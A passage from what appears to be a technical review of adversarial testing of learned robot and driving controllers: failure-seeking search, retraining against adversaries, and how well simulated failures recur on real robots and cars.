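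## What has the search found in learned controllers, and does retraining remove it?

Most of the systems in the studies above run on hand-written rules or conventional control code. A learned controller has usually run for hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes before anyone tests it. In 2018, DeepMind researchers published two studies in which that training had not exposed all the failures worth finding.

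### Failures left over from training

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of learned controller. One drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if its head dropped below a fixed height. The search could vary only the start of each run, either the shape of the track or the humanoid's first pose. It could use only starts that the environment itself could generate, so it could not cause a failure with an absurd pose.

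The median humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the controller was trained on. Most testers would stop much earlier and conclude that it doesn't fall.

Each run was recorded only as a fall or no fall, so there was no robustness score for a search to lower. Uesato and colleagues instead used the starts and results already saved during training, when early versions of the controller often fell. They trained a second neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the start of the run and the stage of training. To test the finished controller, the search draws a batch of random starts, runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the controller fails.

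Another, simpler search replays every start that caused a failure during training, beginning with the most recent. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five controllers.

| Controller | Random starts | Starts that failed in training | Starts chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no failure found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

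For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of a controller fail in similar ways. If a failure depends on a movement that only the finished controller makes, the early versions provide no examples of it, and the predictor may rate the starting conditions that lead to it as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that the assumption held well enough in both of their tests.

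They also used the predictor to estimate the failure probability by importance sampling. Their ideal sampling distribution differs slightly from the one described above, because the same start can lead to a fall in one run and not in the next. If f(x) is the chance of failure from start x, the variance of the estimate depends on the integral of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). A start that fails 1 per cent of the time is therefore sampled a tenth as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one that always fails. If every start either always fails or never fails, √f(x) equals f(x) and q is again the distribution over failures.

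This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. Uesato and colleagues could check the estimates against 20 million random episodes they had also run.

The second DeepMind study, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues), tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. On randomly generated mazes, these agents match human performance on average. The search changed the maze layout to make the agent do as badly as possible, and found mazes in which the agent never reached the goal.

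Some of the mazes were surprisingly simple. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) adds that random sampling almost never produces such mazes, and that the agents still fail in them after many of the walls are removed, so the failures don't require a complicated maze.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes defeating one agent often defeated others, including agents with quite different network designs. This suggests the cause is something the agents shared, such as their training mazes, so replacing the network would probably not remove the failures.

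### An adversary for a walking robot

In both studies the search chose only the setting, and the controller then ran undisturbed. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich instead trained an adversary to disturb a robot throughout the run. They attacked two controllers for ANYmal, the four-legged robot described in the first section.

The simpler controller, the blind controller, came from the open-source training code of Rudin and colleagues. It senses only the robot's own body, not the ground. The other, called the competition controller here, also receives 208 measurements of ground height and has a memory of past observations. The winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground environments, and it rarely fails in the real world.

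The adversary is a neural network that reads the same observations as the controller and chooses a disturbance at every control step. Shi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts:

- −1 for every step in which the robot has not yet failed
- 0.1 × g, where g is −1 when the robot is upright, 0 when it lies on its side and +1 when it is upside down
- 0.05 × the sum of the squared roll and pitch rates, in radians per second
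- 5 × the fraction by which each joint's torque exceeds its limit, added up over all joints

If the robot walks upright and calmly, the adversary receives −1.1 per step. If the robot is tilted by 30 degrees and rolling at 2 radians per second, with one joint 10 per cent over its torque limit, the adversary receives −0.39. The tilt, roll and torque terms therefore reward the adversary for getting closer to a fall before it has caused one. The run ends when the robot falls, which stops the penalties.

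The reward weights must be chosen carefully, as in adaptive stress testing. The adversary gains 1.25 per step while a joint is 25 per cent over its limit, and loses only 1.1 because the robot is still upright. If it could keep a motor overloaded like this, it would earn more by prolonging the run than by ending it. In the experiments, though, these weights did produce falls.

Shi and colleagues tested the parts by removing them:

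| Reward | Training iterations until convergence | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 240 | yes |
| Without the tilt and shaking parts | 650 | yes |
| Without the torque part | 720 | yes |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | no |
| The controller's own reward with its sign reversed | 320 | no |

The last row is the usual choice in adversarial training. It fails here because most of the controller's reward depends on how well the robot walks, for example how closely it follows the commanded speed. A robot that stumbles along keeps collecting penalties, which count as gains for the adversary, while a fall ends the run and stops those gains. The adversary therefore learns to make the robot walk badly without falling.

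### Keeping the attacks realistic

The reward has no likelihood term, so Shi and colleagues kept the attacks plausible by limiting their size and rate of change, based on experience with robots in the field. For example, they ruled out a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot because testing it would reveal nothing about normal use.

Limiting the size of an adversary's perturbations is not enough to make them realistic. Without further constraints, the adversary learned to switch back and forth between the two extremes of its range, whereas real errors in a robot's estimate of its own tilt drift and seldom jump from positive to negative.

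Shi and colleagues therefore added a smoothness penalty on the adversary's network. For each layer, they take the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output, then multiply these sums across the layers and penalize the product to keep it small. With the type of network they used, the adversary's output can change by at most this product times the largest change in any input. If two layers have sums of 3 and 4, and no input changes by more than 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.12. The robot's movements are mostly continuous, so a network that responds gently to them produces disturbances that vary smoothly.

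### Standard tests and human testers

In the first experiment, the blind controller walked the robot forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests with the same limits: a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions every two seconds, and a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. If each test had 1,000 trials, the 3/N rule puts its chance of causing a fall below about 0.3 per cent. This is consistent with the adversary's 100 per cent success rate, because the standard pushes do not depend on what the robot is doing, whereas the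 adversary can wait for the moment when a push from one side does most harm.

People might do better than a fixed test because they can watch the robot and react. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the blind controller with joysticks. The volunteers could push the robot with up to 100 newtons and override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes to attack after learning the controls.

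Three of the 100 volunteers made the robot fall, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary took 1.38 seconds when it was limited to five actions per second and, like the volunteers, had no joint measurements. The falls it caused were also more violent, with the robot's body rolling at 5.0 radians per second, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 in the falls the volunteers caused.

The comparison favours the adversary, which had practised on the same robot throughout its training. A volunteer with a week to practise might have done much better. But many controllers are tested informally in roughly this way, with someone who knows robots pushing them for five minutes, and 97 of the 100 volunteers would have concluded that this one was sound.

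### Combined attacks and trials on the robot

The robot was much harder to make fall when it ran the competition controller. Shi and colleagues let the adversary use three kinds of disturbance: velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its orientation, and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, about the weight of 1.5 litres of water. A disturbance could change by only a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum.

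Researchers trained one adversary for each of three kinds of attack (commands, orientation errors and foot forces) and one for each combination. No single kind made the robot fall, but any two together did, and so did all three. An engineer who tested each kind separately would therefore have passed this controller. The three negative results are less certain than the four positive ones because the adversaries may have missed a way to make the robot fall.

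An adversary can also use the terrain in its attack. In simulation, one that could see the ground turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

For trials on the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately on hardware. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, where an automatic protective stop triggered just before it fell. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both.

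Errors of that size are plausible. When Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own estimate with a motion capture system on flat indoor ground, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees, and errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. But to cause a failure, the errors would also have to follow a harmful pattern while the user gave an unlucky series of commands. The study doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

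The safe result at 2 degrees is weaker evidence than the fall at 3 degrees, because Shi and colleagues scaled down the attack instead of training a new adversary with a 2-degree limit. An attack tuned for large errors may work poorly when shrunk, so a different attack might still succeed at 2 degrees. In a later experiment on push strength, they avoided this problem by varying the limit during training and giving it to the adversary as an input, so that the adversary could adapt to weaker pushes.

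Each training run of the adversary settled on one way of making the robot fail, but changing the reward weights produced others. In one, the body struck a front leg, and in another a knee motor exceeded its torque limit. Neither failure has to involve a fall, so a specification that only forbids falls could miss them. Shi and colleagues also made a different robot fail in simulation. Its conventional controller plans movements from equations, so neural networks are not the only controllers vulnerable to this kind of search.

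### Retraining against the adversary

In counterexample-guided retraining, an engineer searches for counterexamples, which are runs that violate the specification, and retrains the controller on them. The engineer repeats this until the search finds none or time runs out.

The same idea works when the search varies the simulator's physics instead of applying pushes. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes IWOCS, an algorithm that repeatedly finds the dynamics in which a policy performs worst and uses them to guide the search for a more robust policy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem.) IWOCS was competitive with the best existing methods on classical benchmarks.

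Shi and colleagues first allowed the adversary to push the robot sideways in only one direction, and it made the robot fall. They then retrained the blind controller against this adversary. When they trained a new adversary that could push both ways, the robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side that the first adversary had not been allowed to use.

The experiment was deliberately set up to produce this outcome, so it doesn't show how often retraining fails. It does show that retraining protected the controller against what the first adversary could do but not against the mirror image of it, even though the robot's body is nearly symmetrical.

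In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the blind controller with random pushes only within 45 degrees of the forward and backward directions, which left it weak against pushes from the side. The first adversary made it fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the controller resisted pushes to the left but not to the right, and a second adversary found this weakness. After another round of retraining, the robot withstood stronger pushes in both directions. Shi and colleagues tested this last improvement with a series of constant pushes, a weaker test than a third adversary would have been.

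For the competition controller, the adversary could use commands, orientation errors and foot forces from the start. During retraining, each simulated run had a 5 per cent chance of including the adversary, and the other runs had the usual random disturbances. Shi and colleagues kept the share small because an adversary that nearly always wins can make the controller move too cautiously. The retrained robot walked about as well as before. On four kinds of terrain, its average joint torque changed by between −1.76 and +0.42 newton-metres, and its error in following the commanded speed grew by at most 0.008 metres per second.

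New adversaries could not make the retrained controller fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, up from 3 degrees in the original attack. The real robot also stayed up under these attacks while an operator disturbed it further. The retrained controller recovered on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance.

### Would a patched controller pass the same test?

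Any controller can be expected to do well on the cases it was retrained on, so doing well on them doesn't show whether it has learned something general, such as how to widen its stance when it starts to roll, or only how to survive one particular sequence of pushes.

In the replay search of Uesato and colleagues, one of the five humanoid controllers no longer fell from any of the starts that had caused falls during training. A tester who used only those starts would have declared it repaired, but random testing eventually found others from which it still fell.

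Suppose an engineer thinks retraining is equally likely to have repaired a robot or to have patched only one sequence. A repaired robot passes any reasonable test. A patched robot also passes the old sequence, so passing that test leaves the probability of a repair at 50 per cent. If a new adversary would make the patched robot fall nine times in ten, passing a test against that adversary raises the probability of a repair to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent. If the adversary would succeed only one time in five, a pass raises the probability to only 56 per cent.

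How much confidence a clean result justifies therefore depends on how well the search finds the weaknesses that remain. A tester can roughly estimate this by planting weaknesses. The controller that had never trained against sideways pushes had a weakness of this kind, and the adversary found it. Repeating the test with many different planted weaknesses would give a rough success rate, although they may be easier to find than natural ones.

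Tests after retraining differ in how much a merely patched controller could get away with:

| Test after retraining | What the controller needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded disturbances | Recovery from one sequence |
| The old adversary, reacting to the new controller | Resistance to one strategy |
| A new adversary with the same limits | Resistance to whatever this type of search can find within the limits |
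| A new adversary with wider limits | Tolerance beyond the range used in retraining |

The tests of the competition controller reached the last row, so its repair has much better support than a replay would have given it. They still used the same kind of search, types of disturbance and simulator as the attack. Shi and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee finding all weaknesses, and they did not attack the 208 ground height measurements. The whiteboard and the mattress help here because nobody chose them to match the adversary, but they are demonstrations and do not provide a measured failure rate.

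Kohli and colleagues describe how badly a weak search can mislead. Many image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks got essentially every image wrong when researchers attacked the same classifiers with stronger methods.

A controller can also fail in new cases of the same kind it trained on. OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, trained agents on a limited number of levels of the video game CoinRun and tested them on unseen levels from the same distribution. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously on the unseen levels. Similarly, a controller retrained on a handful of recorded failures may still fail in new cases. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by training against the adversary itself, which reacts to the robot and so produces different disturbances in every run.

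The gap is wider when the test cases differ in kind from the training cases. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compares navigation policies trained on different types of generated map. The policy trained on sparse, open maps succeeded in 99.5 per cent of its runs on such maps, but collided in 96.7 per cent of its runs in mazes, which had walls that its training maps lacked. A policy trained on all the map types combined succeeded in 99.1 per cent of runs on sparse maps and 76.7 per cent in mazes, slightly better than the policy trained only on mazes. More varied training closed most of the gap with almost no loss on sparse maps, but nearly a quarter of the maze runs still failed.

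Some training methods do not use an adversary. Kohli and colleagues describe interval bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each part of the network. The final interval contains every output the network could give for those inputs, and training improves the worst end of that interval. No attack within the input range can produce a result worse than this bound.

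The bound can be far too pessimistic. For example, if a network computes a = 2x and b = x, then returns a − 2b, the output is always zero. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, a and 2b both lie between 1.8 and 2.2. The method treats them as independent, so it gives an output range of −0.4 to +0.4. Kohli and colleagues report that training with these bounds still achieved strong results for classifiers of small images. A walking robot is harder because a fall results from many successive controller outputs and the physics between them, and the bounds would have to cover both.

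### Vision-language-action policies

Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) presents a tool for testing such policies. NVIDIA's model GR00T N1.6, after further training on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of its LIBERO runs but in none of the tool's 68 industrial scenarios.

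Kim is the sole author and describes his own company's product, so the claims need a closer look. The tool searched for failures in a scripted pick-and-place program, not a learned controller, using a simulator that varied eight properties, including the object's mass, friction and shape. After 20,000 runs spread evenly over the possible settings, the tool divided the range of each continuous property into ten bands and noted which bands had success rates between 30 and 70 per cent. It then did another 10,000 runs with settings inside those bands, where success turns into failure.

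The bands can hide the combinations that a tester most needs to find. Shape has four values (box, cylinder, sphere and irregular). If the gripper dropped every irregular object at one level of friction and never dropped the others, that band would have a success rate of 75 per cent. The tool would count the band as safe and put none of the extra runs there. Failures were also common in this test. One of the two robot arms failed in two-thirds of the first runs, and random testing finds failures that frequent immediately.

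The extra runs improved the tool's model of risk only a little. Given one failing run and one successful run, the model assigned the higher risk to the failing one 75.4 per cent of the time after the first stage and 78.0 per cent after the second. The two figures come from different sets of runs, so part of the gain may be due to easier cases.

The tool also decides whether a policy may be deployed, and one of its conditions is zero collisions. If the 68 scenarios were random draws from real use, a policy could meet this condition and still collide in about 4 per cent of runs.

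Kim attributes the drop from 97.65 per cent to zero to the change of simulator, from MuJoCo to Isaac Sim, and writes that the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions stayed the same. But the two scores come from different collections of tasks, so differences in task, camera view or physics could each explain the drop, and the comparison can't separate them. All the vision-language-action models in the study scored zero on the 68 scenarios, while the scripted program scored 100 per cent. The models may be unable to do the tasks, but a mismatch in how the tool passes images to them or interprets their commands would produce the same scores. Because every model scored zero, a tester also can't use the result to tell a poor model from a good one.

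Kim also summarises research that stays within one simulator, where the cause of a drop in success is easier to identify. By his account, the LIBERO-PRO study tested models that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of LIBERO tasks, and their success fell to nearly zero after modest changes such as moving the objects, rewording the instructions or altering the starting position. The study attributed this to the models having memorised action sequences and scene layouts, which the original benchmark could not detect because it kept presenting the same layouts.

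## Do failures found in simulation happen on the real machine?

Some failures found in simulation do happen on the real machine. For instance, the false commands and orientation errors that toppled the simulated ANYmal also made the real robot lose its balance. But replaying a few attacks on one robot can't show how far to trust a simulator, because a simulator can both produce failures that wouldn't happen on the real machine and miss ones that would.

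A spurious failure occurs in simulation but would not occur on the real system. Engineers who believe it may retrain a controller to survive something that never happens. A missed failure is a case that passes in simulation but fails in reality. It is the more dangerous error and also the harder one to notice. Testers often repeat simulated failures on the real machine, which tends to expose the spurious ones, but they rarely repeat cases that passed. Measuring both errors requires real runs of cases that failed in simulation and cases that passed.

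### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran tests both in simulation and on a real car. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses neural networks to find obstacles in laser scans. Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but the comparison between simulation and the real car is still worth following step by step.

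The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on. The tests vary the pedestrian's delay before setting off (7 to 15 seconds after the car starts moving), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). Everything else about the pedestrian, including the walking speed of 1 metre per second, stays fixed.

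The team wrote this scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which a program describes a probability distribution over scenes. A Scenic program can give the delay a range of 7 to 15 seconds and draw a new value for each test. It can also place objects relative to each other, for example a pedestrian facing at 90 degrees to the road. A Scenic program therefore works as a disturbance model for traffic. The uniform ranges in this program are a choice, not a measurement of how pedestrians behave.

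VerifAI, a companion toolkit, generates tests from the program. It draws the parameters, runs the simulator, computes the robustness score of a temporal logic specification, and records the parameters in a table of safe cases or a table of failures. It can use an optimiser to choose the next test, but Fremont and colleagues set it to sample from the Scenic distribution, so they tested three parameters at random. *Scenic* (2020) reports another use of the two tools, with 2,000 simulated tests of a driving agent on each of two maps. On both maps, the agent's failures depended mainly on the distance at which a traffic light changed, and most occurred when that distance was between 15 and 25 metres. Running one program on two maps is an easy way to check that a failure isn't specific to one map.

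For the pedestrian, the simulator contained a digital twin of the real site, GoMentum Station in Concord, California. The team drove around the site collecting laser scans, photographs and position data, and turned them into a textured three-dimensional model of the road and its surroundings. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, and the side is 0.95 metres from it.)

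About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases (2 per cent) were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to run on the track. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but their values for the three parameters were close to those of failing cases. S1 and S2 had passed, and all the cases near them were safe. The team did not run another group of simulated failures, which had long delays, because the equipment made them hard to reproduce.

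On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up and calibrating the equipment and another half day on about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run. The table gives the smallest distance in metres, and 2.5 or less is unsafe.

| Case | Simulation | Track runs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
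| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe (62.5 per cent), and 14 of the 15 track runs of the other cases were safe (93.3 per cent).

Eight runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of eight is 24 to 91 per cent, so the simulator's failures might recur on the real machine only a quarter of the time, or nearly always. For the cases that passed, the interval for the chance of an unsafe run is 0.2 to 32 per cent. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent, and the eight runs are four repeats each of two cases from the same cluster of failures. The counts also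 depend on the exact limit. With a limit of 2.4 metres instead of 2.5, four of the eight runs would have been unsafe. With 2.8 metres, a run of S1, which the team had picked as robustly safe, would also have counted as unsafe.

Still, the simulated result clearly helps predict the outcome. If the two were unrelated, there would be less than a 1% chance that five or more of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight runs.

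The robustness score is a poor guide to how serious a run was. F1's collision happened at 2.06 metres, while a run of F2 came within 1.58 metres without a collision. These distances are measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, so a pedestrian beside the car can be closer than one the front bumper has hit. A search that minimised this score would select a close pass along the door over a frontal collision.

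### The case that passed

M3 is the only missed failure in the study. In simulation, the pedestrian sets off after 9.97 seconds, walks 4.92 metres and hesitates for about one second, and the car stays 5.85 metres away. On the first track run, the car came within 1.94 metres. At that moment the time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed) fell to 0.75 seconds, the lowest in any of the 23 runs. On the next two runs the car passed at 6.36 and 5.73 metres, close to the simulated distance.

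M3 had the second safest score of the seven cases, ahead of S1. The only warning was that it lay next to failing cases. A tester who took only the few passing cases with the lowest robustness scores to the track would have left M3 out, so it seems better to also check what happens when the parameters change slightly, though this lesson comes from a single case.

The near miss has two possible explanations, which call for different fixes. The dummy may have set off early or late, because the equipment could not start it automatically and a person had to watch a countdown and press the trigger. The track run would then have been a different test from the simulated one. Alternatively, the timing may have been right, and the real car behaved differently from the simulated car.

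To separate the two, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual timing from the track recordings and reran the simulations with it. But accurate position logs existed for only four runs, one of which the results list as a run of "S3", a case that does not exist. M3's near miss was not among the four, so nobody knows whether the simulator would have shown the danger with the true timing.

For the four runs they could check, the team measured how far the car's simulated path deviated from its real one. The Skorokhod distance gives the worst deviation at any point, counting a metre of position or a second of timing as one unit. Dynamic time warping gives a typical deviation along the whole path. They simulated each run five times with identical settings, which also shows how much the simulations differ from one another.

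| | Real against simulated | Simulated against simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Worst deviation (Skorokhod) | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Typical deviation (time warping) | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The Skorokhod distance can, in principle, extend a safety guarantee from the simulator to the road. If the real car always stays within some distance of the simulated one, any simulated run with a safety margin larger than that distance is also safe in reality. The largest margin among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, and the smallest worst-case deviation was about 5 metres, so the guarantee applied to none of them.

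The simulator itself was deterministic, so the variation in the right-hand column came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The same disturbances therefore did not always produce the same run. F1 failed in simulation by only 0.27 metres, so a repeat with identical settings might have passed. Fremont and colleagues suggest that cases whose simulations agree with each other are more likely to reproduce on the track.

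They also list possible causes of differences between the simulation and track tests: GPS errors in the starting position, sparser simulated laser points, rendered camera images and different computers running Apollo. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

They replayed the track logs to find out why the car behaved unsafely, and offer these explanations as hypotheses. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In one run of F2, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, including M3's, the planning software switched back and forth between yielding and going first.

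F1's two unsafe runs therefore had different causes, a missed detection in one and indecision in the other. A report that a simulated failure recurred may mean only that the car came too close again. The team diagnosed the track runs but not the simulated ones, so fixing whatever went wrong in the simulated F1 might not fix the fault that caused the real collision.

### Noise on a rover's camera

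Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) made a larger comparison, using a fully learned controller, in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. A neural network steers a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot, around a track marked with coloured tape, using only the robot's front camera. The tests add random noise to up to ten small circular patches of the camera image, covering less than a tenth of the pixels.

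An evolutionary search chose the patches. It looked for noise that changed the steering command as much as possible, on average over 51 representative images, while altering few pixels. The search did not simulate the robot at all. Only afterwards did the researchers run the resulting 600 patterns in Gazebo, a robot simulator, where a median of 70 per cent of the patterns from each search drove the rover off the track. They then picked 30 patterns that had caused a failure and 30 that had not, and ran each once on the real rover. Each pattern also had two simulated runs, which gives 120 comparisons:

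| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on in simulation | 28 | 31 |

Simulated failures recurred on the real rover 95 per cent of the time. Simulated passes were much less reliable, since the real rover left the track in 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulated rover passed, or 47 per cent.

Sohail and colleagues also report that simulation caught 67 per cent of the real failures. That figure depends on their having picked equal numbers of patterns that failed and passed in simulation. Suppose the real failure rate within each group stays the same. If 70 per cent of patterns fail in simulation, as in the full set, simulation would catch 82 per cent of the real failures. If only 2 per cent fail, as with the pedestrian, it would catch about 4 per cent, because nearly all the real failures would be among the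 patterns that passed in simulation.

The number of comparisons overstates the evidence because each physical run counts twice. There were 60 real runs, and 43 ended off the track. The same double counting affects the finding that patterns which fail sooner in simulation also fail sooner in reality (a correlation of 0.62). The published significance level of 2.5 in 10 million is what 58 independent pairs would give, but only 27 patterns failed in both settings. With 27 pairs, the significance level is about 6 in 10,000, which is still convincing.

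The main difficulty is that the simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. The researchers wanted to see whether failures carry over between layouts, and they use the difference to explain why the real rover failed sooner. But the difference also affects the counts. The rover has less room to recover from a steering error on a tighter track, so patterns that were harmless on the oval could cause failures there even if the simulated camera and physics were accurate. The harder course also makes simulated failures more likely to recur, which inflates the 95 per cent figure. Both rates would probably be lower on matching tracks.

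Reports from industry are consistent with the high recurrence rate. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers reviewed failures found by a search tool called Surrealist and said they matched failures they had seen on real robots. One engineer would still repeat the tests on hardware. These reports are based on memory rather than counts, and engineers can't easily recall how many simulated failures never occurred on real robots.

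### Failures that the simulator causes

A search favors anything that lowers the score, including errors in the simulator's physics. The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing doesn't prevent this if the error appears under ordinary conditions, because the resulting failure then counts as likely.

A simulator error can go unnoticed in a popular test suite. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined more than ten robot manipulation models on five simulated benchmarks in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. In one episode, the model LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure by the model.

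The cause is in PhysX, the physics engine. When PhysX checks whether two shapes touch, it discards triangles below a fixed size, including small pieces of the basket's thin wall. It then calculates an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the wall, although they don't touch. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, so the engine throws the can. When the researchers placed a can in the basket at 300 slightly different positions with no robot present, PhysX threw it in 91 per cent of them. The failures in the study come from ordinary benchmark runs, but an adversary that could influence where the robot puts the can would probably find this flaw quickly.

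Zhou and colleagues built a tool, SimuGuard, that screens for such events in three steps:

1. It watches every physics step for an object that touches something and suddenly moves faster than gravity or the robot can explain. An object that has dropped 5 centimetres can be moving at about 1 metre per second, so the tool keeps such an event only if the speed exceeds 1.5.
2. It replays the episode exactly, by rebuilding the starting scene and repeating the recorded motor commands.
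3. It replays the episode again with one setting changed. From a tenth of a second before the event, PhysX may push the affected object out of an overlap at no more than 1 metre per second.

If the replay succeeds with the setting changed, the robot's actions were good enough and the physics engine caused the failure. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA failed 44 times, and 40 of these failures included a false ejection. When replayed with the speed limit, 21 of the 40 succeeded. As a control, the team applied the limit to 133 episodes without an ejection, and no outcome changed.

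The false ejections also produced false successes. Of 19 successful episodes that contained a false ejection, 10 failed in the corrected replay. In some of these, the ejected can had presumably landed back in the basket by chance. A tester who checks only the failures for simulator errors would miss these cases and overrate the controller.

Changing the size limit in PhysX removed the cause of the false ejections. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, and no false ejections occurred. The repair also changed which of five models ranked first. The original engine put HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked the models in the same order as tests on a real robot.

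A person still needs to check the automatic detector's output. Engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flagged events on the can task, but on two other benchmarks only 26 and 30 per cent of the flagged events they checked were real errors. The detector also detects only one kind of error, so the team needed a separate rule for objects that stuck to an open gripper, which they found on one of those two benchmarks.

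### Telling a real failure from a spurious one

A simpler check is to run a controller that ought to succeed. If it fails in the same way, the simulator is a likely cause. The benchmark's demonstration script knows the exact position of every object, yet it also failed on the can task in 22 of the starting scenes, and 16 of those failures contained an ejection.

Real-world recordings can also help check whether a failure comes from synthetic sensor data, as when a car's software does not recognise a rendered pedestrian. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and Junges, 2021), the tester writes the failing scenario as a Scenic program, and an algorithm searches labelled recordings for matching scenes. The tester then feeds the sensor data from those scenes to the system. If the system also misses the real pedestrian, the rendering did not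 cause the failure. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) applies the idea to labelled sequences from any kind of sensor, and notes that finding no matches suggests the scenario is missing from the training data.

But if the search finds nothing, the failure may or may not be spurious, and rarer failures are less likely to turn up. A recording also doesn't react to the car, so it can show that the software overlooks a pedestrian but not whether the car would then have hit anyone.

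Sometimes a simulated failure can be traced to a cause outside the simulator, which is strong evidence that the failure is real. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to pick up objects and tested successive versions in a simulator that gives up realistic images for speed and variety. One version often grasped the object but barely lifted it. The researchers traced this to their training data, which people had recorded with a hand-held gripper. Many moments after the grasp contained almost no movement. After the researchers removed those moments, the next version did better both in simulation and on the robot.

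To check the simulator in general, they sent four versions to an evaluator who didn't know the simulated results. The 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated episodes produced similar rankings of the versions. Four is a small number to compare, though, because two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly by chance one time in 24.

### Correcting a simulated rate with a few real trials

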